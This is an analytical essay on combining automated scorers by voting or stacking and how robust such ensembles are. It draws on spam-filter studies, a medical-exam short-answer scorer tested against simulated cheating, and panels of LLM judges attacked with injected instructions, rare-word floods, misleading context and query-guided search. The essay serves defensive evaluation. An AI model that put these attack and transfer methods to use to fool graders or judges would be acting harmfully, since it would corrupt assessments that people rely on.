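If the set of permitted changes is symmetric, meaning every change has an equal and opposite counterpart, the middle term averages to zero. For the standard symmetric sets, the last term is a constant times the sum of squared weights, which is exactly the ridge penalty. If each score is equally likely to move by any amount between −ρ and +ρ, λ = nρ²/3. The 0.5 in the earlier example corresponds to random changes of up to 1.22 standard deviations in either direction. In experiments on synthetic and real data, this averaged version predicted new cases better than the worst-case version.

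Neither result quite describes cheating. Averaging over symmetric changes models noise, but an examinee wants only to raise scores. Bertsimas and Ma show that the equivalence with ridge fails when the permitted changes are not symmetric. The worst-case result allows for a hostile adversary, but it limits the total change across all the training answers and does not directly cover one large change to one new answer.

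The form of the limit on the adversary also matters. Suppose the adversary can change every individual score by up to ρ, with no overall budget. The attack then adds to the ordinary error a worst-case penalty between ρ times the sum of the absolute weights and √n times that amount, where n is the number of answers. With 1,000 answers, the upper bound on the penalty is about 32 times the lower bound. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that when the equivalence between robust and penalised regression fails in this way, the two may have no solution in common, whatever the size of the penalty in the penalised regression.

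### Attacks on a few scorers

If an attack on a single new answer changes the scorers' outputs by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the ensemble's score changes by Σ wⱼδⱼ. How far the attacker can move the score depends on what limits these changes.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest possible change in the ensemble's score | Penalty that targets it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared changes add up to at most ε² | ε × square root of the sum of squared weights | Ridge-type |
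| Absolute changes add up to at most ε | ε × largest absolute weight | Cap on the largest weight |
| Each scorer changes by at most ε | ε × sum of absolute weights | Lasso, which penalises that sum |

Under the first limit, one large change counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, so the attacker does best by moving every scorer a little, and ridge suits this case. Under the second, the attacker changes only the scorer with the largest weight, so the natural defence is to make that weight small. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, call these dense and sparse attacks, and derive the same pairing of attacks with penalties for linear classifiers.

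The third limit describes an attack that can move every scorer at once. If the weights are all positive and add up to 1, such an attack raises the combined score by ε however the operator distributes the weights. Lasso can reduce the total weight, but it tends to drop some scorers altogether, which leaves fewer for an attacker to fool.

Many attacks on text scorers are closer to the second case. A string of fake marking examples may fool LLM judges but have no effect on a feature-based classifier. If the scorers return probabilities, fooling one of them can move the total by at most its weight, so capping the largest weight limits the effect of fooling any single scorer. To move the total by 0.5, an attacker must fool at least two scorers if the largest weight is 0.35, and at least three if it is 0.20.

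In the example with A and B, least squares with weights capped at 0.40 gives A 0.40 and B 0.34. Ridge gives A the same weight but B less. With the cap, an attack on A causes a shift of 1.11 standard deviations, compared with 1.30 under ridge, and the correlation with the true score is 0.774, compared with 0.782.

Spreading weight evenly can be a disadvantage when the scorers differ in quality. In the invented example of an examinee who lists several diagnoses, stacking rejected the answer only because it relied mostly on the two LLM judges. Equal weights would have given a total of 0.54, enough to accept it. Capping the weights limits the damage if a heavily weighted scorer fails, but it gives more influence to scorers that may be less reliable. With only five scorers, the cap also can't be lower than 0.20, because the weights must add up to 1.

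### Evidence from spam filters

The best evidence on even weights comes from spam filtering, where the attacker wants a low score instead of a high one. A linear spam filter gives each word or test a weight, adds the weights of those present in an email, and blocks the email if the total is too high. The sender can lower the total by removing words with high positive weights or adding words with negative ones, and needs only a few changes if a few words carry most of the weight.

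Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, tested whether combining classifiers spreads the weights more evenly. From a public collection of 75,419 emails, they trained on 20,000 and tested on the next 20,000. They built the classifiers by bagging, which trains each one on a random sample of the emails, and by the random subspace method, which trains each one on a random subset of the words or tests. Averaging linear classifiers produces another linear classifier, so the combined filter is as fast as a single one.

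Their measure of evenness runs from 0, when only one weight is nonzero, to 1, when all the weights are equal in size. For filters based on 20,000 words, bagging raised evenness only modestly. With 20 support vector machines (SVMs), a standard kind of linear classifier, evenness rose from 0.233 to at most 0.274. Even so, bagging always made the filters harder for an attacker who knew the weights to beat, and it slightly improved accuracy on unaltered emails. The random subspace method never made the SVM filter more robust, although it sometimes made the weights a little more even.

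A second experiment, on the widely used spam filter SpamAssassin, is closer to stacking. SpamAssassin adds up the weighted results of several hundred yes/no tests, some of which depend on the output of a separate text classifier. Biggio and colleagues used the 549 tests active in their data and compared learned weights with the defaults, which the developers had adjusted by hand. The last column gives the share of unaltered spam caught, converted from their accuracy measure and averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%.

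| Source of the weights | Evenness | Unaltered spam caught |
|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's developers | 0.601 | 97.4% |
| Logistic regression | 0.200 | 98.4% |
| One SVM | 0.147 | 98.3% |
| 20 SVMs, each using a random 50% of the tests | 0.365 | 97.3% |
| 20 SVMs, each using a random 30% of the tests | 0.434 | 96.8% |

Only nine of the tests, all tied to the text classifier, were highly informative, and the learning algorithms probably gave them most of the weight. A meta-model can likewise give most of its weight to its best scorer. Against an attacker who knew the weights, the developers' version was much more robust than either single classifier, but it lost about one percentage point of accuracy. The random subspace ensembles matched it against strong attacks and sometimes did better.

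The benefit depended, however, on what the attacker knew. Against an attacker who was partly wrong about which tests mattered, the single classifiers held up about as well as the developers' weights, and against random changes they held up better. An attacker who knew the weights of the word-based logistic regression filter could lower its detection rate to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words. An attacker with partial knowledge had to change more than 60, and one choosing at random more than 400. An exam candidate who makes one blind attempt is more like the random attacker.

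Demontis and colleagues tested the penalties on SVMs trained on the 200 most informative words, using 500 emails for training and 500 for testing, and repeated the experiment five times. The attacker knew the weights and tried to change as few words as possible. The SVM with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changed words grew, and was much more robust than the standard SVM with its ridge-type penalty. On images of handwritten digits, the ranking depended on the attack, as the theory predicts. The penalty on the largest weight worked better when the attacker concentrated on a few pixels, while the ridge-type penalty worked better when the attacker changed many pixels slightly.

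They also found an exception in a test on malicious PDF files, where the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. One classifier with less even weights beat the standard SVM, because the evenness measure counts every weight, including those that such an attacker can't exploit. This matters for marking because attacks on text scorers also usually push in one direction, so the operator should look at the weights on scorers that an attacker can push upwards.

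Similar accuracy on ordinary data does not guarantee similar robustness to attack. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) compared eight spam filters that performed almost equally well on unaltered emails. Under attack, their performance declined at very different rates, although all of them missed every spam email once the attacker could change between 30 and 50 words.

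These experiments are only a partial guide to stacking. A spammer can change one word and leave the rest alone, but an examinee can't set one scorer's output directly. All the scorers receive the same altered text, so a change aimed at one may change the output of several.

### Training the meta-model on attacks

A combining rule trained only on honest data can fail badly when one input is false. In the same paper, Biggio and colleagues tested a security system that combines a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher. Its rule compares how likely a pair of match scores is for a genuine user and for an impostor, using estimates from data that contained no fakes. Without fakes, the system accepted 90% of genuine users and only 0.1% of impostors. With a perfect copy of the right face, 10% of impostors got in, and with a perfect copy of the fingerprint, about 70% did. They acknowledge that perfect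 copies are a pessimistic assumption, but the result shows that an attacker doesn't have to fool both matchers. Impostors without a fake presumably almost never produce a good fingerprint match, so under the rule a good match is near-proof of identity.

Adding attacked answers with their correct marks to the meta-model's training data changes the weights it learns. In the earlier example of A and B, if 10% of the training answers carry an attack that inflates A by 2 standard deviations, and these answers are otherwise typical, the attack adds 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the variance of A's scores. It doesn't change A's covariance with B or with the true score. In the formula for the weights, the attacked answers therefore add 0.36 to A's diagonal entry and nothing to B's, just as a ridge penalty on A alone would.

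Least squares then gives A a weight of 0.31 and B a weight of 0.42. On honest answers, the correlation with the true score falls from 0.801 to 0.761. The attack on A now shifts the score by 0.87 standard deviations, less than under any ordinary ridge penalty in this example. But inflating B alone, an attack that wasn't in the training data, shifts the score by 1.18 standard deviations, compared with 0.75 under the ridge weights.

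If the attacked training answers inflate both scorers' scores, training on them reduces the shift only from 1.97 to 1.90, because there is no unaffected scorer to give more weight to. The meta-model needs at least one scorer that the attack doesn't affect, and training data that show which one it is.

If the operator generates many attacks from one template, all of them should go into the same fold. Otherwise, a scorer that has learned to recognise the template will look robust in the out-of-fold predictions and get too much weight, even if a slightly different attack would fool it.

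Anticipating attacks during training doesn't guarantee robustness. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) compared a standard SVM with three learning methods that simulate an attacker. On spam, with 1,000 words as features, all four performed similarly on unaltered emails. Only two of the three resisted manipulation better than the standard SVM, and those two had learned more even weights. The same two also resisted manipulation better on malicious PDF files, though they caught slightly fewer of the unaltered ones.

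A linear meta-model also gives each scorer the same weight on every answer, so it can't reduce A's weight when A's score looks suspicious. In the example, the gap between A and B on honest answers has a standard deviation of 0.45, so an attack that inflates A by 2 shifts the gap by about 4.5 standard deviations. The operator could send answers with a gap above 1.5 to a human marker. If honest gaps follow a normal curve, this would catch nearly nine in ten of these attacks on otherwise average answers, and flag fewer than one honest answer in a thousand. It would miss an attack that inflates both scores equally, because the gap wouldn't change.

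## A controlled test on medical exam answers

The comparison between voting and stacking has so far used calculations, invented examples and spam filters. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues tested both methods on short answers from a medical exam. They added thousands of simulated attempts to cheat and measured how many got credit from one scorer, from a majority vote and from a ridge-regression meta-model. Six of the seven researchers work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, the American organisation that runs the exam.

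### The exam and its scorer

The data consist of 36,735 answers from 24,235 students to 71 questions. Each question begins with a stem, a paragraph describing a patient, and then asks for a short answer, such as the most likely diagnosis. In one, a 26-year-old man who had a respiratory infection two weeks ago now has tingling fingers, weak limbs and no tendon reflexes. The right answer is Guillain-Barré syndrome.

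These 71 questions apparently come from *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023), which converted them from multiple choice. In that study, students sat a real internal medicine exam and could write at most 60 characters per answer. Two nurse practitioners and two physician assistants marked every answer separately, and three physicians settled any disagreements. If the later data were marked the same way, the marks on honest answers should be reliable.

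The scorer under attack, ACTA, is a similarity matcher. Suen, Yaneva and colleagues (2023), in *ACTA*, explain how it works. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each answer into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, and their distance is 1 minus the similarity. Training takes pairs of answers to the same question and reduces the following loss:

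- same mark: distance²
- different marks: (0.5 − distance)² if the distance is below 0.5, and otherwise 0

A right and a wrong answer 0.3 apart have a loss of 0.04, so training pushes them further apart. Once they are 0.5 apart, the loss is zero, and training can focus on pairs that the model still confuses.

If the best match for a new answer falls below a set similarity, ACTA sends the answer to a human marker instead of copying a mark. Suen and colleagues mainly used a threshold of 0.95. With 80% of their data available for training, that left 172 of about 2,500 test answers for people to mark. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 left at most one, and accuracy on honest answers stayed high. They listed gaming as a topic for future work.

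A matcher like this may wrongly accept an answer that lists more than one diagnosis. If a student answers "Guillain-Barré syndrome or multiple sclerosis", the most similar stored answer may well be "Guillain-Barré syndrome", which a human marked correct. Honest students probably write few such lists, so ordinary training does little to make the model reject an answer because of the extra diagnosis.

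### Simulated cheating

The strategies come from an earlier study by several of the same researchers, *The vulnerability of AI-based scoring systems to gaming strategies* (Baldwin, Yaneva and colleagues, 2025), which tested six strategies on a similarity-based scorer. Five reused material from the question stem: random words, a run of consecutive words, random medical terms, keywords chosen by an expert, and a summary by GPT-3.5. According to Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues, these earned credit 6% to 16% of the time. The sixth, listing several answers of which only one was right, earned credit 57% of the time.

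The new study simulated three adversarial strategies. A stem-word answer is a sample of words from the patient's description, sometimes consecutive and sometimes restricted to medical terms. A case summary is ChatGPT's short version of the description. A mixed answer combines the correct response with a plausible wrong one, and the exam's marking rules give it no credit.

These procedures produced far too many answers to use, so the researchers kept a random 5%: 14,657 stem-word answers, 573 case summaries and 584 mixed answers. They labelled all of them incorrect, including three that exactly matched a real correct answer.

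ACTA, trained at this point only on honest answers, marked other honest answers very well. Its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that deserved credit with the share of deserving answers it accepted, was 0.98 out of 1. But it also accepted 6.1% of the stem-word answers, 18.9% of the case summaries and 43.5% of the mixed answers. A student torn between two diagnoses would therefore have had a good chance of getting credit by writing down both.

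### Two training experiments

The researchers then tried adversarial training in two experiments. In the first, they added 70% of the simulated answers from every strategy to the training data and tested on the other 30%. This measures how well a scorer resists cheating that its operator has anticipated. In the second, they trained on two strategies and tested on the third, and repeated this until each strategy had been left out of training.

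The researchers also used four more language models: ClinicalBERT, BioBERT, SciBERT and BlueBERT. All four are versions of BERT, the network on which Sentence-BERT is based, but their developers had trained them on medical or scientific text. The researchers trained each model further on the simulated answers and then combined the four with ACTA, once by majority vote and once by ridge regression. The paper's text describes combining embeddings, but its workflow diagram shows five predicted scores going into each rule. The researchers presumably combined the scores, since majority voting requires a prediction from each model.

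The table gives the false positive rates for the simulated answers.

| Strategy tested | Strategies in the training data | ACTA alone | Majority vote | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem words | None | 6.1% | – | – |
| Stem words | All three | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Stem words | The other two | 6.7% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Case summaries | None | 18.9% | – | – |
| Case summaries | All three | 3.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
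| Case summaries | The other two | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Mixed answers | None | 43.5% | – | – |
| Mixed answers | All three | 4.1% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Mixed answers | The other two | 6.7% | 7.6% | 6.8% |

### Training did most of the work

When the training data covered all three strategies, ACTA's false positive rate on mixed answers fell from 43.5% to 4.1%. Combining ACTA with four more models lowered the rate to 3.5%. Training therefore accounts for 39.4 of the 40 percentage points of reduction. It accounts for 15.3 of 16 points for case summaries, and for 4.4 of 4.7 points for stem words when the models are combined with ridge regression.

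This way of counting slightly understates the ensembles' effect, because they could only remove false positives that remained after training. Ridge removed between 15% and 19% of those, which is a modest improvement, and majority voting did practically as well on these known strategies.

The known-strategy test was also easy, because the same procedure generated the training and test answers for the same 71 questions. On average, each question had about six mixed answers in the training data and two or three in the test data. ACTA could therefore sometimes reject a list simply because it closely resembled a stored one marked incorrect.

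The results on strategies left out of training are more informative, and ACTA improved substantially on two of the three. Its acceptance rate for mixed answers fell from 43.5% to 6.7%, even though its simulated training answers contained only stem words and case summaries, with no lists. For case summaries, the rate fell from 18.9% to 4.0%. For stem words, it rose slightly from 6.1% to 6.7% after training on the other two strategies.

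The researchers' figures don't support their conclusion that a scorer learns most from strategies that often succeed, such as mixed answers, and less from weaker ones. The largest improvement, a fall of 85% on mixed answers, came from training on the two weaker strategies. Training on the two stronger ones did not improve ACTA's performance on stem words.

The number of simulated answers may be a better explanation. Stem words make up 93% of them, so excluding these left only 1,157 for training, compared with more than 15,000 in each of the other two tests. The study doesn't separate the effect of the number of simulated answers from the effect of their type.

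Unseen stem words are also the only case where combining models clearly helped more than adversarial training. Ridge accepted 4.0% of them, a third less than ACTA accepted before any adversarial training. An ensemble might catch some tricks that an operator didn't expect and so left out of training. But on unseen mixed answers, majority voting did worse than ACTA alone and ridge did no better.

### What the other four models added

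The ensembles improved on each individual model in ten of the twelve comparisons, although the paper's general summary reports an improvement for every strategy. The two exceptions are the comparisons with unseen mixed answers, and the individual models' results help to explain them. The table covers only the experiment with unseen strategies. One row shows what a majority vote would have achieved if the five models had failed independently at their average rate.

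| Scorer | Stem words | Case summaries | Mixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTA | 6.7% | 4.0% | 6.7% |
| ClinicalBERT | 6.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| BioBERT | 6.4% | 3.7% | 8.2% |
| SciBERT | 6.4% | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| BlueBERT | 6.1% | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| Majority vote, if failures were independent | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Majority vote, measured | 5.3% | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Ridge, measured | 4.0% | 2.9% | 6.8% |

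On mixed answers, all four added models were easier to fool than ACTA. Majority voting was harder to fool than any of the four but easier to fool than ACTA, which they could outvote. Ridge stacking was about as hard to fool as ACTA. It may have given ACTA more weight than the other models, but the paper doesn't report the weights.

The majority vote would have failed much less often if the five models had failed independently. Its measured failure rate was about 15 times the independent rate on unseen mixed answers and more than 20 times on unseen stem words. The gap was even wider on known mixed answers, where the models failed 4.0% of the time on average. Independent failures at that rate would have given the vote a failure rate of 0.06%, but the measured rate was 3.5%. The five models must therefore have accepted largely the same answers, and the ensemble was close to the lowest failure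 rate that any majority vote could reach with those shared failures.

The small gains from voting aren't surprising, because all five scorers are relatives of BERT and were trained on the same simulated answers. Four had also been specialised for similar kinds of text. Scorers this similar tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't correct. The result doesn't show that voting among more varied scorers would help as little.

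### How many answers the differences amount to

Some of the test sets were small, so the rates are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The known-strategy experiment used 30% of the 573 case summaries for testing, or about 172. ACTA accepted about six of these (3.6%) and the five-model ensembles accepted about five (2.9%), a difference of one summary.

The paper gives no confidence intervals. A standard 95% interval runs from 1.2% to 6.6% for five acceptances out of 172, and from 1.6% to 7.4% for six. Another sample of summaries could easily have reversed the order. The same is true for known mixed answers, where 4.1% and 3.5% correspond to seven and six answers out of about 175.

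These counts are approximate because some of the published rates don't correspond to a whole number of answers out of 172. The test set may have been a slightly different size, or the rates may be averages over several runs. (The stated numbers of honest training and test answers also add up to 250 more than the stated total.)

Each test on an unseen strategy apparently used all the simulated answers of that kind, so the counts are larger.

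| Unseen strategy | Answers tested | Accepted by ACTA | Accepted by majority vote | Accepted by ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem words | 14,657 | 982 | 777 | 586 |
| Case summaries | 573 | 23 | 19 | 17 |
| Mixed answers | 584 | 39 | 44 | 40 |

Ridge beat majority voting on all three types of adversarial input, but by only two case summaries and about four mixed answers. Most of its lead came from stem words, where it accepted about 190 fewer answers than majority voting and nearly 400 fewer than ACTA. If the 14,657 answers were independent, chance could not plausibly explain gaps that large.

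The simulated answers are not fully independent, because they all reuse the words of 71 question stems. A few unusually vulnerable questions could therefore account for much of the difference. The researchers plotted the embeddings for two of the questions, and the simulated answers overlapped heavily with the correct ones for one question but lay well apart from them for the other. The paper reports only overall rates, not results for each question, so readers can't tell whether ridge did better across the exam or only on a handful of items.

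### Gaps in the comparison

The most important missing result is for an ensemble without adversarial training. The paper's tables have a column for it, but Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues give the same three rates, 6.1%, 18.9% and 43.5%, for all five models and both ensembles. Five different networks are unlikely to produce identical results on three strategies, so the column appears to repeat ACTA's baseline. The study therefore doesn't establish what voting or stacking would achieve alone, or how much of the improvement in the first table would have come from combining the models if that had been done before adversarial training.

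The paper also doesn't give the size of the ridge penalty, say whether the meta-model was fitted on out-of-fold predictions, or identify the answers used to fit it. If those answers included examples of the strategy under test, the meta-model's training data covered a strategy that the five models' training data did not, and the comparison with majority voting was unfair.

The paper also gives no F1 score on honest answers for majority voting or ridge, though it reports that ACTA kept a score of about 0.98 after training on two strategies. It doesn't give the cut-off for ridge either, so ridge's lead on stem words could come from better use of the five scores or just from a stricter cut-off, which would also reject more good answers.

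Even a tiny loss of accuracy on honest answers would matter, because they far outnumber attempts to cheat. Suppose 100 of 10,000 exam answers are mixed answers of a known kind. ACTA would accept about four of them after adversarial training, and the ridge ensemble would accept three or four. If the ensemble also misjudged one more honest answer per thousand than ACTA, it would add about ten errors while preventing fewer than one.

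It is also unclear what happened to simulated answers that resembled nothing in ACTA's store. In normal use, they would go to a human marker, who would presumably reject a string of stem words. The paper mentions the similarity threshold but gives neither its value nor the number of simulated answers that fell below it. The published rates could therefore overstate the risk to the exam.

Finally, no examinee wrote any of these attacks. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues acknowledge that simulations may miss the variety of people's behaviour when the stakes are high. Real candidates also react to the defence, as Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*. Candidates for the Pearson Test of English memorise model essays with gaps for the topic, and Pearson built a detector that compares each essay with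 a list of known templates. In a test on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates and wrongly flagged none of the others.

After its release, the detector caught a steadily smaller share of essays. Candidates had switched to new templates, and online influencers were telling their followers that the algorithm had changed. Each update raised the detection rate, which then fell again as candidates heard about the change. The company withheld the rates. Known-strategy results like those for ACTA may be a fair guide to the first weeks after an update. The unseen-strategy results are probably a better guide to the months that follow, but those attacks were also fixed in advance, and nobody adjusted them to get past the ensemble.

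### GPT-4's different errors

The study also tested GPT-4, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2023, as an LLM judge. The test used 100 answers of each kind and three versions of the prompt. The best version supplied only the question and the student's answer, with no examples of correct answers.

| Answers | False positive rate, GPT-4 | False positive rate, ACTA trained on all three strategies |
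|---|---|---|
| Stem words | 11% | 1.7% |
| Case summaries | 3% | 3.6% |
| Mixed answers | 1% | 4.1% |

GPT-4 was best at rejecting mixed answers and worst at rejecting stem words, the reverse of ACTA. On mixed answers it was clearly better than the untrained ACTA but not clearly better than the trained one, because with only 100 answers of each kind, the 95% interval for the rate at which it accepted them runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. It was also clearly weak on stem words, where the interval runs from 6% to 19%.

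The researchers read GPT-4's explanations for its mistakes. When it accepted random stem words, it had often worked out the diagnosis from the question and then credited the student with it. The LLM grader in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) failed in a similar way. It rejected more than 90% of empty or manipulative answers, but when the whole answer was a word like "solution", it sometimes reconstructed a correct justification from the reference material and gave credit for it.

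GPT-4 accepted some case summaries because they listed symptoms that pointed towards the right answer. One read "man, 36, suffers sleepiness, ED, weight gain, hypertension", and the correct answer was a sleep study. It accepted another that mentioned hemolysis, the destruction of red blood cells, although the correct answer also had to name the cause. The few mixed answers that GPT-4 accepted contained the right diagnosis next to one that it treated as harmless or closely related.

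Later work supports parts of this pattern. The judges that Khatore and colleagues tested also mostly resisted hedged answers, though they had a reference answer. In Walsh and Ivan's test, restating the question did not raise scores even though it made answers 77% longer on average, but the restatement followed a real answer. A stem-word answer contains only words from the question, so a judge could more easily fill in the missing diagnosis itself.

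The ensemble of BERT models lacked a scorer that fails on different answers from the others. If an operator accepted an answer only when both GPT-4 and the trained ACTA accepted it, and their failures were independent, stem words would get through about 0.2% of the time and mixed answers about 0.04% of the time, far below any measured rate. The real figures would be higher if the two scorers tend to fail on the same answers. Case summaries seem the most likely to get past both, since a list of telling symptoms might also be close to a correct answer in ACTA's store.

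Adding GPT-4 as one more voter would achieve much less. The BERT models mostly fail together, so they would still outvote it on many of the answers that fool them. Stacking could give GPT-4 more weight if the meta-model's training data included mixed answers. That extra weight would help against mixed answers but hurt against stem words.

The researchers tested none of these combinations. Requiring both scorers to agree would deny marks to some students who had earned them. GPT-4 marked 93% of honest answers correctly, and its other reported rates imply that it rejected about 7% of the honest answers that deserved credit. The operator could instead send every disagreement between the two scorers to a human marker, as ACTA already does with answers it can't match.

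## Tests of LLM judge panels under attack

In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) attacked panels of LLM judges built by different companies, which the medical exam study had not tested. They found that large panels were much harder to fool than most single judges. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reprints the main results with wider error margins and a more cautious explanation. Both publications describe the same experiment, so the thesis is not a replication.

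### The judges, the attacks and the voting rule

The five judges were three open models (Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion) and two proprietary ones (GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus). For each kind of attack, each judge evaluated 200 texts, 50 from each of four tasks: predicting which answer people prefer, rating responses to search queries, comparing models on MT-Bench (a standard set of questions), and reviewing code. An attack succeeded if it moved the score by at least 2 points or changed the verdict in a comparison.

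The judges faced four kinds of attack: a direct instruction, a flood of rare words, misleading context, and an automated search guided by the judge's responses. The first three did not depend on which judge was marking. The search could query its target up to 1,000 times per attack, which makes it the strongest kind of attack, at least against the judge it queries.

Some attacks assumed that the attacker could only submit a text, as an examinee can. Others assumed access to the judge's instructions. Averaged over the judges, the search succeeded 53.2% of the time in the first case and 68.5% in the second. The five judges' published rates average 58.6%, so they probably mix the two cases and overstate what an examinee could achieve. Maloyan and Namiot don't report panel results separately for the two cases. The distinction matters for voting because an attacker who can rewrite instructions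 that all the judges share can attack the whole panel at once.

The panels had three, five or seven judges. They decided verdicts by majority and numerical scores by the median, and a decision needed at least 60% agreement. On a two-way verdict, this threshold affects only the seven-judge panel. Two votes out of three are 67% and three out of five are 60%, but four out of seven are only 57%, so an attack on that panel has to win five votes. In Maloyan's version of the procedure, cases below the threshold go to a human reviewer. Neither publication reports how the experiment counted these cases. If a 4–3 split counted as a failed attack, some of the seven-judge panel's advantage comes from the stricter rule.

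### The choice of baseline

The table gives the attack success rates.

| Judge or panel | Direct instruction | Rare words | Misleading context | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
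| Three judges, same architecture | 38.5% | 32.7% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| Three judges, mixed | 29.3% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 39.4% |
| Five judges, mixed | 18.7% | 15.3% | 22.5% | 26.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed | 12.4% | 10.2% | 15.8% | 19.3% |

Maloyan reports that panels of five to seven judges cut the success rate of the automated search by 47 to 55 percentage points. The baseline is Gemma 3 4B, the weakest judge, against which the search succeeds 73.8% of the time, compared with 26.8% against a panel of five and 19.3% against a panel of seven. Claude 3 Opus, at 42.9%, is a fairer baseline, because an operator who can put it on a panel could also use it alone. Compared with Opus alone, a panel of three lowers the success rate by 3.5 points, a panel of five by 16.1 and a panel of seven by 23.6. For the direct instruction and the rare words, a panel of three lowers it by half a point.

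The smallest of these improvements, from 42.9% for Claude to 39.4% for the three-judge panel, is within sampling error. The 2025 paper gives Claude's rate a margin of ±3.7 points, but the usual formula for 200 trials gives ±6.9, as does the thesis. The three-judge panel's margin is ±6.8. The panels of five and seven judges were clearly harder to fool than Claude, but not clearly different from each other.

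The baseline also affects Maloyan's estimate of whether a panel is worth using. He divides the gain in robustness by the sum of the lost quality and the added cost, all on a scale from 0 to 1. For seven judges, this is 0.55 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 5.5. With Claude as the baseline and the other terms unchanged, it is 0.24 / 0.10 = 2.4. The cost term covers only the extra waiting time when the judges run in parallel, not the sevenfold increase in model calls.

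There is a mathematical reason to compare a panel with its best member. Maloyan proves a result about ensembles that average their members' output probabilities. Let D measure how far an edit to the text moves a model's output, using any of several standard distances between probability distributions. Then for m judges

D(ensemble) ≤ (1/m) × [D(judge 1) + … + D(judge m)]

If an edit moves three judges' probabilities of "correct" by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the average moves by at most 0.3. Averaging therefore protects an operator who might otherwise have picked the worst judge, but the edit can still move the average more than it moves either of the other two judges. The proof doesn't cover voting, for which the evidence is only experimental.

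Maloyan also ranks panels above three simpler defences, which screen texts for odd statistics, for known phrases, and for signs of manipulation picked up by a trained classifier. In the thesis, the search has a success rate of 42.1% against all three filters together and 19.3% against seven judges. These rates aren't comparable, because in the 2025 paper the 42.1% is the share of attacks that the filters fail to detect, and an undetected attack still has to fool the judge. If evading the filters and fooling the judge were independent, an attack would get past the filters and Claude 3 Opus 0.421 × 0.429 = 18% of the time. That is about the same as the panel's rate, with one LLM judge instead of seven. Assuming independence makes the filters look more effective than they are, because the search tried to evade detection and fool the judge at the same time. Maloyan and Namiot also give no false-alarm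 rate for honest texts. Still, their data don't establish that a panel is the better choice.

### Mixed panels

According to *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, three judges with mixed architectures were harder to fool than three with the same architecture, by 7 to 9 points for every kind of attack. The paper reports that the difference is significant at the 1% level. For the automated search alone, a simple comparison of two samples of 200 doesn't support that, because the difference is 8.2 points and the margin of error is nearly 10. A test on matched texts might support it, and the fact that mixed panels did better against all four attacks is some evidence for a real difference.

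Maloyan and Namiot never name the members of these panels. Their appendix gives settings for two more open models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini, which brings the total to seven, just enough for the largest panel. But no more than two of the seven come from the same family, so the same-architecture panel must have included an unlisted model or used one model more than once, unless "architecture" meant something broader than family. Repeating a model with the same prompt would add almost nothing, because the judges ran at temperature 0, where a model gives practically the same output every time.

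Maloyan omits this row from the thesis. He calls the weakness of same-family panels a preliminary observation and says that measuring it needs a separate study. The idea is plausible and consistent with what happened with the five relatives of BERT, but this experiment provides little evidence for it.

### How transfer limits a vote

A text tuned to fool one judge wins a panel's vote only if it also fools enough of the others. Maloyan and Namiot tested whether attacks that had worked on one judge also worked on the rest.

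| Worked on | Tried on | Direct instruction | Rare words | Misleading context | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 62.6% | 50.5% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Open | Proprietary | 28.7% | 22.4% | 32.5% | 35.2% |
| Proprietary | Open | 45.3% | 38.6% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
| Proprietary | Proprietary | 25.2% | 20.8% | 29.4% | 31.8% |

Suppose a panel consists of Gemma 3 4B, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and an attacker tunes a text against Gemma. The text fools Gemma 73.8% of the time and each of the other two judges 35.2% of the time. To win the vote, it must fool at least two of the three. If GPT-4 and Claude fail independently, the chance of fooling at least one of them is 1 − 0.648² = 58%, so the attack wins 0.738 × 0.58 = 43% of the time, not counting texts that fail on Gemma but fool both of the others. If exactly the same texts fool GPT-4 and Claude, the figure drops to 26%, because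 the attacker no longer has two separate chances at the second vote.

When two other open judges replace GPT-4 and Claude, the transfer rate is 58.3% and the attack succeeds 61% of the time, compared with 43% against the mixed panel, so the proprietary judges make a large difference. But 43% is no better than the rate against Claude alone when the search targets Claude directly. The panel helps mainly if the attacker can run the search on Gemma but not on Claude.

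For a panel of all five judges, the same calculation gives 47% when the attacker tunes against Gemma 3 4B and 28% when he tunes against Claude. Tuning against the strongest judge works less well because so many of those attempts fail at the first step. An attacker with a free model at home is therefore at little disadvantage, and Maloyan concludes that an operator can't rely on keeping the judges' identities secret.

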